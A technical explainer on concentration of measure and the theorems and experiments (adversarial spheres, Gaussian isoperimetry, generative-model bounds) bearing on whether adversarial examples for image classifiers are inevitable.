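# Concentration of measure and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

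## What the claim says and the geometry behind it

An adversarial example is an input to a classifier, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly, in a carefully chosen way, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Concentration of measure is a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost all of the probability lies within a short distance of any set that holds a fair share of it. In 2018 several groups of researchers proved that in a space with this property, any classifier that makes some errors has a wrongly labelled point close to almost every input, however it was designed or trained. Most of the later disagreement is about whether photographs lie in such a space.

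The puzzle dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give a label of their choosing. They found a hardly visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One small network for handwritten digits misread only 1.64% of its test images. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise about five times as strong made it err on only 5% of them. Every image therefore had misclassified images close to it, even though random noise rarely produced one. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified a fair share of the altered images.

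Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, credit Biggio and colleagues with the same discovery in the same year, and review the defences that followed, most of which attackers quickly broke. Most explanations at the time blamed the network for being too linear or having weights that were too large. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that such explanations assume a flaw in the architecture or the training, and proposed that the geometry of the data might be responsible instead. A better network could avoid such a flaw, but if the geometry is responsible, the only remedy is to make far fewer errors, as discussed below.

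Researchers have not settled whether adversarial examples come from geometry and data or from network architecture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same question.

### The claim and its terms

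The claim is that if inputs come from a probability distribution that concentrates under some measure of distance, and a classifier is wrong on more than a negligible share of them, then almost every input lies within a distance ε of a point the classifier gets wrong. Here ε is small compared with the typical size of an input.

A related version of the theorem doesn't require the classifier to make errors. If the classifier gives no single label to more than half of the probability, then almost every input has a nearby point with a *different* label, which may or may not be wrong. Both versions show only that the nearby point exists, and finding it might take an attacker an impossible amount of computation.

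A classifier is any rule h that gives each input x one label from a fixed list. The true labelling c gives each input its correct label, for instance the one a careful person would choose. The error region E is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the error rate μ(E) is the probability that a random input falls in E. Each input is a list of n numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

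Three measures of distance are common. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of a change, the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that change. A change can be small by one measure and large by another. Shifting every value of the 32-by-32 image by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of 0.55 and an ℓ0 distance of 3,072. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by all three measures. The rest of this section uses the ℓ2 distance unless stated otherwise.

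The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, is A together with every point within ε of it. Nearly all the theorems reduce to a lower bound on the probability of A_ε.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers define adversarial examples differently, and this causes some of the apparent contradictions between their results. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what each compares with h(x′), the label the model h assigns to the altered input x′.

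| Definition | x′ is adversarial for x if it is close to x and | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the label is wrong for x′ itself | No |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the label differs from the classifier's label for x | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the label differs from the true label of x | Yes |

The definitions coincide if the classifier was right about x and the small change did not alter the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call the second assumption truth proximity. For photographs, both assumptions usually look safe. If a network recognises a peacock, and a change that nobody can see makes it output "scorpion", the new label is wrong for the new image, differs from the network's old label, and differs from the true label of the old image.

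Without these assumptions, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues show this with strings of zeros and ones, where distance is the number of bits changed. In one example, the true label is "yes" exactly when two particular bits are both 1, but a learner has chosen a rule that outputs "yes" only when those two bits and eighteen others are all 1. On a random string, the rule almost always outputs "no". To change that output, an attacker must turn every zero among the twenty bits into a one, which takes about ten flips on average, so the rule looks robust under the prediction-change definition. But the attacker can cause an error by making just the two label-determining bits equal to 1, which takes about one flip on average, because the true label is then "yes" while the rule still outputs "no".

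For a perfect classifier, the definitions diverge in the opposite direction. If h and c agree everywhere, the error region is empty, so the classifier is infinitely robust by the error-region definition. It still has prediction-change examples wherever the true label changes nearby, which may be next to nearly every input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are the same condition for a perfect classifier.

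The 2018 theorems differ in which definition of an adversarial example they use. Gilmer and colleagues use the error region, as does *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018). *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses prediction change. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance condition, which compares the new label with the class that the original input came from.

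### Why a random point lies near the equator

Concentration is easiest to see on a sphere. A random point on the sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. If the first axis runs north–south, the first coordinate is the point's height above or below the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, this height is typically about 0.018, compared with 1 at the north pole.

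An average leaves room for exceptions, but here they are extremely rare. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, gives a short proof. If the height is at least s, then the first two squares together come to at least s², and the remaining n − 2 squares add up to at most 1 − s². Those n − 2 coordinates, taken alone, are a uniformly random point of the solid ball in n − 2 dimensions (Archimedes knew the three-dimensional case). The share of that ball within radius r of its centre is r to the power n − 2. So

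P(|x₁| ≥ s) ≤ (1 − s²)^((n−2)/2),

which is roughly exp(−ns²/2) when s is small.

On an ordinary globe, with n = 3, a random point has a 90% chance of being more than 0.1 above or below the equatorial plane. For n = 3,072, the formula gives a chance below one in five million.

Nothing in the argument depended on which axis was called north. The same holds for any equator, provided one chooses it before drawing the point. (No point is near *every* equator at once, since each point is itself the pole of one.)

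A hemisphere therefore expands very fast. The southern hemisphere holds half the probability. Its ε-expansion adds a strip just north of the equator, and nearly all the northern points lie in that strip.

### From hemispheres to arbitrary sets

The error region of a neural network is unlikely to be a hemisphere and may consist of many thin, tangled pieces that nobody can describe. A theorem about every classifier needs a bound that holds for error regions of every shape, which isoperimetric inequalities provide.

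The familiar isoperimetric inequality is that a ball has the smallest surface area among bodies of equal volume. In *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, Talagrand (1994) prefers the equivalent form that a ball has the smallest t-expansion among bodies of equal volume. This form also makes sense for large t. Talagrand attributes the impression that large t is uninteresting to "our deficient intuition", which works only up to three dimensions.

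Paul Lévy found the corresponding fact for the sphere. Among all subsets of the sphere with a given probability, the spherical cap (the piece cut off by a plane) has the smallest ε-expansion. A cap of probability one half is a hemisphere, so the ε-expansion of any set of probability one half is at least as large as the hemisphere's.

The concentration function puts this into one number for each distance. For a space with probability measure μ it is

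α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

In words, α(ε) is the most probability that can remain out of reach after one takes a set holding at least half of the space and expands it by ε. A space concentrates if α(ε) falls to almost nothing while ε is still small. For the sphere, with distance measured along the surface, Talagrand gives the bound

α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n−2)ε²/2).

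With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 1.4%, so at least 98.6% of the sphere lies within 0.05 of every set that covers half of it. For comparison, the distance from pole to pole is 3.14. On a globe, expanding a hemisphere by 0.05 increases its share of the surface from 50% to 52.5%.

Many other spaces behave this way, including product spaces and Lévy families. The cube of pixel values has its own inequality.

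*Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024) gives a version of the result for functions, which mathematicians often use. Let f be any function on the sphere whose value never changes by more than the distance moved. Then f exceeds its median by t or more with probability at most C·exp(−cnt²), where C and c are fixed constants. The distance from a point to the error region is a function of this kind. So on a high-dimensional sphere, almost all inputs are at about the same distance from the nearest error, and Gilmer and colleagues saw this narrow spread in their experiments. There is no large set of safe inputs in the interior of a class, contrary to the low-dimensional picture.

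### The Gaussian case, with numbers

In Gaussian space each of the n coordinates is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The isoperimetric inequality here is due to Sudakov and Tsirelson, and independently to Borell, who derived it from Lévy's result in the 1970s. It is the most convenient of these inequalities to calculate with. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so that Φ(a) is the probability that one normal draw comes out at most a. Then

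if μ(A) = Φ(a), then μ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε).

The sets that expand least are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the inequality is exact for them. The half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a). Expanding it by ε moves the boundary outward by ε, so the expanded set has probability Φ(a + ε). The hard part of the theorem is proving that no other set of the same probability expands less.

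For a set with probability 1%, a = −2.326, since Φ(−2.326) = 0.01. Expanding the set by ε = 4.65 gives a + ε = 2.324, and Φ(2.324) is about 0.99. So about 99% or more of the probability lies within a distance of 4.65 of any such set.

In one dimension, 4.65 standard deviations is an enormous distance. But the inequality does not depend on n, while the length of a typical vector grows with n. As Fawzi and colleagues note, the average length is between √(n−1) and √n, or about 55.4 for n = 3,072, so a step of 4.65 is 8.4% of the vector's length. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, the typical length is 388, and the same step is 1.2% of that length.

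The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Probability of the set | Expansion that surely reaches 50% | Expansion that surely reaches 99% | The latter as a share of typical length, n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 9.8% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 12.8% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 15.0% |

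Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes the error set ten million times smaller but less than doubles the distance to it. A defender would therefore need far fewer errors to increase that distance substantially.

### From sets to classifiers

The bound becomes a statement about classifiers when the set A is the error region E. The ε-expansion of E contains the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and those that have an error within ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability of this expansion, μ(E_ε). Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a classifier with 99% accuracy has an adversarial risk of at least 99% once ε reaches 4.65. The proof uses only the classifier's error rate, μ(E), so depth, architecture, training data and defences affect the bound only by changing that rate.

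The figure is also the best a defender can achieve at that error rate, and reaching it requires a classifier whose mistakes all lie on the far side of one flat boundary. If the mistakes are scattered, the nearest one is closer.

In the prediction-change version, A is one of the classes. Suppose a classifier divides Gaussian space into two classes of probability one half each. Class 1 has a = 0, so its expansion by 2 covers at least Φ(2) = 97.7% of the space, including all but at most 2.3 of the 50 percentage points that belong to class 2. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so at least 95.4% of all inputs are within a distance of 2 of a point with the other label, even if the classifier makes no errors. That distance is 3.6% of the typical length.

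That ought to raise a suspicion, because the argument applies to the true labelling just as well. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, have a small example that makes this plain. Points lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions. Those in the northern hemisphere belong to class A and those in the southern hemisphere to class B, so the truth is simply the sign of x₁. Their proof needs only Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative exceeds a with probability at most its average divided by a. The average of x₁² is 1/n. Setting a = 1/√n gives

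P(|x₁| ≥ n^(−1/4)) ≤ 1/√n.

For n = 3,072, at least 98.2% of the points have a height below 0.134. This bound is cruder than Klartag's, but its proof takes two lines. Almost every point is therefore a short step from the other class, and that step changes the output of the perfect classifier, which uses only the sign of the height.

The perfect classifier is vulnerable nearly everywhere under the prediction-change definition, but it has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, and it doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. Truth proximity fails in this example because the point has crossed into the other hemisphere, where the new label is correct.

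People's labels for photographs do seem to survive small changes, which gives reason to doubt that photographs concentrate. Suppose that images filled a space like the Gaussian one, and that cats and dogs each made up a tenth of them. By the first row of the table, 99% of all images would be within 3.61 of a cat. Even if the remaining 1% were all dogs, at least nine dogs in ten would be within that distance of an image that people call a cat. Human vision would then be about as fragile as the networks are. Fawzi and colleagues conclude something similar for their own setting, that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, a smooth generative model with many dimensions cannot accurately describe natural images.

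Human labels can be stable while classifiers are fragile if the classes lie well apart but the probability within each class is concentrated. No small step would then turn a dog into a cat, but if a classifier got a small share of the dogs wrong, nearly every dog would be close to a misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset with this arrangement. Its two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so no change shorter than 0.3 can move a point from one class to the other.

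## January 2018: any error on a sphere lies close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2018 under the title *Adversarial Spheres*. They wanted a task whose data distribution they could write down exactly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so nobody can say for certain whether an altered photograph could have come from that distribution. Several defences of the time relied on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data distribution, where a second model could detect them or push them back.

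### Two spheres and an attack that stays on them

The two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions for most of the experiments. Half of the points lie on each sphere, spread evenly, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point came from. A simple rule classifies every point correctly by checking whether its length is above or below 1.15, halfway between the two radii.

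Gilmer and colleagues used 50 million freshly drawn points to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate was probably around one in ten million or less.

Their attack starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's score for the wrong sphere. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the center. The point stays on its sphere, so its true label cannot change and it is exactly as likely under the data distribution as any other point. Any mistake found this way is an adversarial example under the error-region definition, regardless of whether a person would still give the old label.

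The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. So a typical test point was much closer to an error than to any other test point.

When the attack could leave the sphere, it found even closer errors, at a mean distance of 0.08. These points were on average 1.07 from the origin, about halfway from the inner sphere to the ideal boundary. Errors therefore occurred both on and off the data, and a defence that only looks for points off the data would miss the errors on it.

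Gilmer and colleagues also continued the attack past the first error to find the worst one they could. The network still confidently labelled some points of length greater than 2 as "inner sphere". In a flat slice through the space along two random directions, the network's boundary was very close to the ideal circle, but in a slice along two of the worst directions, the network mislabelled the whole outer circle. Random sampling almost never produces a point near such a slice.

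None of this happened in low dimensions. With n = 2 and only 100 training points, the same network made no visible errors on either circle. According to the first version of the paper, the highest dimension at which the attack found no errors was about 60. According to the final version, the attack failed below 100 dimensions. Apparently the network learned the entire boundary correctly in those cases.

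### The quadratic network

The error region of a ReLU network is too complicated to describe with a formula, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler model, which they called the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its input. The output is the sum of these squares, multiplied by one learned number and added to another. If one rotates the axes suitably, the output becomes

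λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₙzₙ² − 1,

where z is the rotated input and the coefficients λᵢ depend on the learned weights. The network's answer is "inner" if this is negative and "outer" if it is positive, so its boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin.

Inspecting the coefficients is therefore enough to check for errors. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients and can exceed 1 only if some coefficient does. If λᵢ is greater than 1, the point where axis i meets the inner sphere is an error. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R² = 1.69, and the point on axis i is an error if λᵢ is less than 1/R², or about 0.592. So the network makes no errors exactly when every coefficient lies between 0.592 and 1.

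The network reached that state when it was trained on fresh points at every step, and it then had no adversarial examples. It did not reach that state with a fixed training set, although it again made no errors on 20 million random points. The paper gives two different results for the fixed training set. In the text of the final version, 325 of the 500 coefficients are out of range and the estimated error rate is 10⁻²⁰, while in a figure caption 394 are out of range and the error rate is 10⁻¹¹. These probably describe different networks, because the first version's caption gives a training set of 100,000 points for the 10⁻¹¹ network, and the text gives a training set of a million.

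How can a network be so accurate with most of its coefficients wrong? A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the sum averages all 500 coefficients, and those that are too high offset those that are too low. To estimate the error rate, write zᵢ as uᵢ divided by the length of u, where the uᵢ are independent standard normal draws. A point on the inner sphere is then an error when the sum of (λᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. By the central limit theorem, that sum is roughly normal, with

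mean m = Σ(λᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(λᵢ − 1)²,

so the error rate is about Φ(m/s).

In an extreme case, half of the 500 coefficients are 0.55 and the other half are 1.05, so all of them are out of range. But m is −100 and s is about 10.1, so the error rate on the inner sphere is below one in 10²², and the rate on the outer sphere is about the same. A typical inner point is nevertheless only about 0.46 from an error. An attacker can reach that error by moving the point until the axes with the higher coefficient account for 90% of its squared length instead of 50%. Gilmer and colleagues warn that the normal approximation may be inaccurate this far into the tail, though it matched the observed error rate wherever errors were common enough to measure.

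Ordinary training doesn't remove these errors, and it can create them. In one run, the researchers started the quadratic network from a perfect setting, with every coefficient in range, and then trained it. Within 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples again, even though the average loss on test points kept falling. The average loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, which can happen while some coefficients drift out of range.

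A network may need to be much larger to make no errors than to make almost none. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units can have at most 1,000 non-zero coefficients, so in 2,000 dimensions at least half of its coefficients are zero and therefore wrong. Yet when Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network, they estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer.

### Deriving the bound

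Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, μ the share of the sphere that E covers, and d(E) the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest point in E. The theorem gives an upper bound on d(E) that depends only on μ and n.

The probability that a random point is more than ε away from E is 1 − μ(E_ε). By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, a cap expands least among sets of the same size, so this probability is largest for every ε when E is a cap. Integrating this probability over ε gives the mean distance to E, which is therefore also largest for a cap.

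What remains is to work out the mean distance to a cap. Let the cap consist of all points whose height x₁ is greater than a/√n. The height of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so the cap covers a share μ = 1 − Φ(a) of the sphere, and a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). A point at height x₁ has latitude arcsin(x₁), and its shortest way into the cap is due north, through an angle of

arcsin(a/√n) − arcsin(x₁).

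For nearly all points these heights are small, and the arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself. The angle is then close to a/√n − x₁. Since x₁ averages zero, the mean distance is about

d(E) ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Counting points inside the cap as distance zero, rather than as a negative distance, raises the mean by less than 0.2% for μ = 1%. On a sphere of radius 1, the angle equals the distance along the surface, and for steps this short the straight-line distance is practically the same.

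The proof in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of √2 in the distance to the cap. That factor is correct for the full straight-line distance from the equator to the pole, which is 1.41 for a gain in height of 1, but not for a short step north from near the equator, where the distance and the gain in height are almost equal. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted omits the factor and agrees with their simulation of a million random points. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which is stated only up to a constant.

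For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and the formula gives the following limits.

| Dimensions n | Greatest possible mean distance to an error, radius 1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.104 |
| 3,072 (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels) | 0.042 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 0.006 |

The image sizes only give a sense of scale, since nothing so far implies that images lie on a sphere. To double the first distance to 0.208, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.7 in a million.

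By the same formula, at an error rate of one in ten million in 500 dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.23. The ReLU network's mean distance was 0.18, so its errors were somewhat closer than the geometry requires.

### How closely trained networks followed the curve

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the mean distance to the nearest error, and the distance for real networks could have been far smaller. Gilmer and colleagues tested this with three architectures in 500 dimensions: the small ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and more than 29 million parameters. They trained each on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply. At several times during training, they estimated the error rate on the inner sphere from 100,000 random points, and the mean distance by running the on-sphere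 attack for 1,000 steps from each of 100 random points.

For all three architectures, the measurements lay close to the curve for a cap. This surprised the researchers, since nothing in the training requires a network's errors to cluster around one pole. The quadratic network's result can be partly explained by its geometry. Its errors on the inner sphere are the points outside the ellipsoid, and these form a single connected region whenever two or more coefficients are greater than 1. There is no comparable argument for the large ReLU network.

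The agreement may be slightly weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The attack doesn't always find the nearest error, so the measured distances are if anything too long, and some networks appeared slightly better than the optimum. The comparison also leaves out the most accurate networks, because their errors were too rare to show up among 100,000 points.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on this dataset, vulnerability to small changes is "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed". If that also held for images, the question would become why networks make any errors at all.

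The distance to the nearest error does not determine how hard it is for an attacker to find. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) studies the quadratic network on the same spheres, with an attacker who has a limited number of queries and can change the input by up to 0.1. In that analysis, a more accurate network has a stronger guarantee against this attacker.

### The same test on handwritten digits

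In the paper's appendix, Gilmer and colleagues ask whether a similar theorem could hold for MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Such a theorem would have to cover every set that holds 1% of the images. A single set far from most images would limit how strong the theorem could be, so they looked for one.

They tried half-spaces because the worst case on the sphere is a half-space cut. On a sphere, all half-spaces of the same probability are equally far away, since no direction is special. In MNIST, however, about 100 directions account for most of the variation among the images. The researchers took the direction of greatest variation and placed the flat boundary so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. The region beyond the boundary also held 1% of the test images, and the mean distance from the test images to that region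 was 6.59.

| Error set on MNIST | Share of images | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of an ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of a network trained on adversarial examples | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The ordinary network made fewer errors than the half-space, but its errors were five times closer, so its error rate cannot be what forced them to be so close. The last row shows a network that Madry and colleagues trained on images altered by an attack. It made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, but they were almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat below 5.0, since attacks tend to overestimate it, but they accepted that the training had moved the errors further away.

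The longest possible MNIST image, which is all white, has length 28. On a sphere of that radius in 784 dimensions, the mean distance to a set of probability 1% would be at most about 2.3. The half-space is nearly three times as far away, so the analogy with a sphere fails for any radius an MNIST image could have.

This was good evidence, in the same paper as the theorem, that the sphere result does not carry over directly to images. It leaves open whether any practical training method could produce a classifier whose errors all lie in such a half-space. The figure of 6.59 is only a lower limit on the greatest possible distance, because another set of the same size might be further away. Later researchers used half-spaces in a similar way to estimate the limits for other datasets. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also thinks the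 sphere bound alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### Robust classifiers for the same spheres

Even on the spheres, the theorem rules out only robust classifiers that make a noticeable share of errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) notes that the simple rule of comparing a point's length with 1.15 has an adversarial risk of zero for changes smaller than 0.15. No classifier can withstand larger changes on both spheres, because the gap between them is only 0.3.

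A very small model can express this rule. In *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned* (2023), a single neuron with a squared term perfectly separated two noisy spheres of radius 1 and 0.7 in every dimension tried. But that experiment measured accuracy on random samples, and the quadratic network shows that such accuracy guarantees little.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, made the same point with a rule that measures a point's length but ignores 10 of its 500 coordinates. The rule is nearly 100% accurate on random test points. But an attacker can move any point on the outer sphere around that sphere, putting more of its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the rule classifies it as "inner". This attack fails on points on the inner sphere, because ignoring coordinates can only reduce their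 measured length. The attacker can instead lengthen such a point along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The rule still classifies it as "inner", which is now wrong, and a test that checks only for changed predictions would miss the error.

These rules come from people who already knew that the classes were spheres. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, found a method that needs only training points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. The method links every pair of points closer than about 1.49. All the inner points then form one tightly linked group, and each outer point stands alone. A new point counts as inner if it joins the group, and moving it by up to 0.0375 almost never changes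 which links it has. (A nearest-neighbour classifier fails here, because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer ones.)

Garg and colleagues proved that this classifier is almost perfect even under attack. This is consistent with the theorem because the share of points on which the classifier fails shrinks exponentially as n grows. For an error rate μ that small, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the √n in the denominator, so the permitted distance no longer shrinks with the dimension.

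Głuch and Urbanke start instead from any accurate classifier and repair it. They cut the space at random into cells less than 0.3 across, so that no cell contains points from both spheres, and give each cell the label that the original classifier gives to most of the data in it. A cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier was wrong on at least half of its data, so the error rate at most doubles. An attacker can then succeed only against a point in a wrongly labelled cell or close to a cell's border. In high dimensions more of the space is near a border, so the distance the method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the limit for a cap of fixed probability shrinks only as 1/√n.

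Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied another failure on concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions. Earlier work had found that a network can mislabel every one of its training points once each is moved straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere. Bachmann and colleagues traced this to the output bias, the constant that the last layer adds to its result. With a larger initial bias or more training data, the network labelled all of the moved points correctly, though this doesn't show that it had no errors elsewhere on the spheres. They blame the dataset for the failure, because the label depends only on a point's length, whereas the networks they studied tend to rely on its direction.

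## February 2018 onwards: images drawn from a smooth generative model

Photographs don't lie on a sphere, so a theorem about them needs a more believable assumption about where they come from. In February 2018 Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a generative model produces them. Such a model is a function g, usually a neural network, that turns a latent vector z into an image g(z). The latent vector is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

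The latent vectors therefore follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them whatever the images look like, even if the images occupy only a thin sheet in the n-dimensional space of pixel values. The remaining step is to convert distances between latent vectors into distances between images, which requires g to be smooth.

Fawzi and colleagues express smoothness through a modulus of continuity, a function ω such that two latent vectors a distance t apart always give images at most ω(t) apart. In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. If the latent vector moves by no more than ω⁻¹(ε), the image changes by no more than ε.

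### From latent vectors to images

The in-distribution robustness of an image is its distance to the nearest image that g can produce and that the classifier labels differently. Its unconstrained robustness is its distance to the nearest differently labelled image, whether or not g can produce it, so unconstrained robustness is never larger than in-distribution robustness. Both measures use the prediction-change definition.

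To bound the in-distribution robustness, take a class i that holds at most half of the images, and call its share pᵢ. Collect all the latent vectors whose images the classifier puts in some other class. They have probability 1 − pᵢ, which one can write as Φ(aᵢ) with aᵢ ≥ 0. Expand this set by s = ω⁻¹(ε). By the Gaussian inequality it then has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + s), so at most 1 − Φ(aᵢ + s) of the probability in class i is still out of reach. Every other latent vector in class i has a differently labelled one within s, and the two images differ by at most ε. Adding up the classes gives

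P(a change of size ε alters the label) ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − Φ(aᵢ + s)).

The tail of the normal distribution shrinks quickly. For a ≥ 0, 1 − Φ(a + s) is at most √(π/2)·exp(−s²/2) times 1 − Φ(a). Since 1 − Φ(aᵢ) = pᵢ and the shares add up to 1, the sum simplifies to

P(a change of size ε alters the label) ≥ 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2).

With a Lipschitz generator and a change of size 2L, s is 2 and the right-hand side is 83%. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of an image. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about √d. If L = 1 and d = 100, a change of 2 is 20% of a typical image's length, which people would probably notice. If L = 1 and d = 10,000, it is only 2%. The alarming conclusion therefore holds only if L stays far below √d as d grows, which the theorem does not guarantee.

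A classifier is more vulnerable when there are more classes, because each class is smaller and closer to the rest. Using the sum above, at least half of all latent vectors lie within 0.67 of another class when there are two equal classes, within 0.36 when there are ten, and within 0.20 when there are a thousand. The paper also gives a simplified formula for K equal classes, which multiplies the exponential term by a second one. The second exponent is printed with ε where it should have ω⁻¹(ε), as the paper's lemma shows. For L greater than 1, the printed formula overstates the vulnerability.

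The calculation is exact if distances in latent space carry over unchanged to images and a flat boundary separates two classes in latent space. The corresponding boundary between images may be very crooked. A classifier with fragmented classes is much less robust. For example, if two classes alternate in a checkerboard pattern of unit cubes in a latent space with d = 100, at least 99.4% of the latent vectors are within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4% for a flat boundary.

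### Unconstrained changes, shared changes and imperfect generators

Fawzi and colleagues showed that anyone who has g can modify a classifier f so that it keeps at least half of its in-distribution robustness even when the attacker can leave the set of generated images. A limit much stricter than the in-distribution one therefore cannot hold for every classifier. Given an input x′, the modified classifier finds the nearest generated image and outputs the label that f gives it, so the labels of generated images stay the same. Suppose an attacker changes the label by moving a generated image x to x′. The generated image nearest to x′ then has a different label from x, so it is at least the in-distribution robustness r away from x. It is also no further from x′ than x is, so by the triangle inequality x′ must be at least r/2 from x. In practice, it is difficult to obtain an accurate g and to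 search its outputs for the nearest image.

The same geometry gives an explanation for the observation by Szegedy and colleagues that altered images often fool several networks. Take two classifiers that disagree on a share δ of the images, and suppose that no class holds more than 1/2 − δ of them. For each class, expand the set of latent vectors that *neither* classifier puts in that class. The result is that a single change of size ε alters both classifiers' labels on at least

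1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(ε)²/2) − 2δ

of the images. If each classifier errs on 1% of images, δ is at most 2%, and a change of size 2L that works on both exists for at least 79% of images. This is weaker than what the experiments found. An attacker who searches for a change using one network has no assurance of landing on the shared one, and in practice such changes often transfer anyway.

No generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, so the bound also has a version for approximate generators. The mismatch is the 1-Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance generated images must move for their distribution to match the real one. Suppose each real image is paired with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is W. If the generated partner has a different label, moving the real image to it changes the label. If not, one can continue from the partner to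 the nearest image with a different label. The average unconstrained robustness of real images is therefore at most W plus the bound for generated images, provided ω is concave. For ten equal classes the average latent distance is at most 0.47, so a generator with Lipschitz constant L gives a bound of W + 0.47L. With a poor generator, W could easily be the larger term.

### The measurements of 2018

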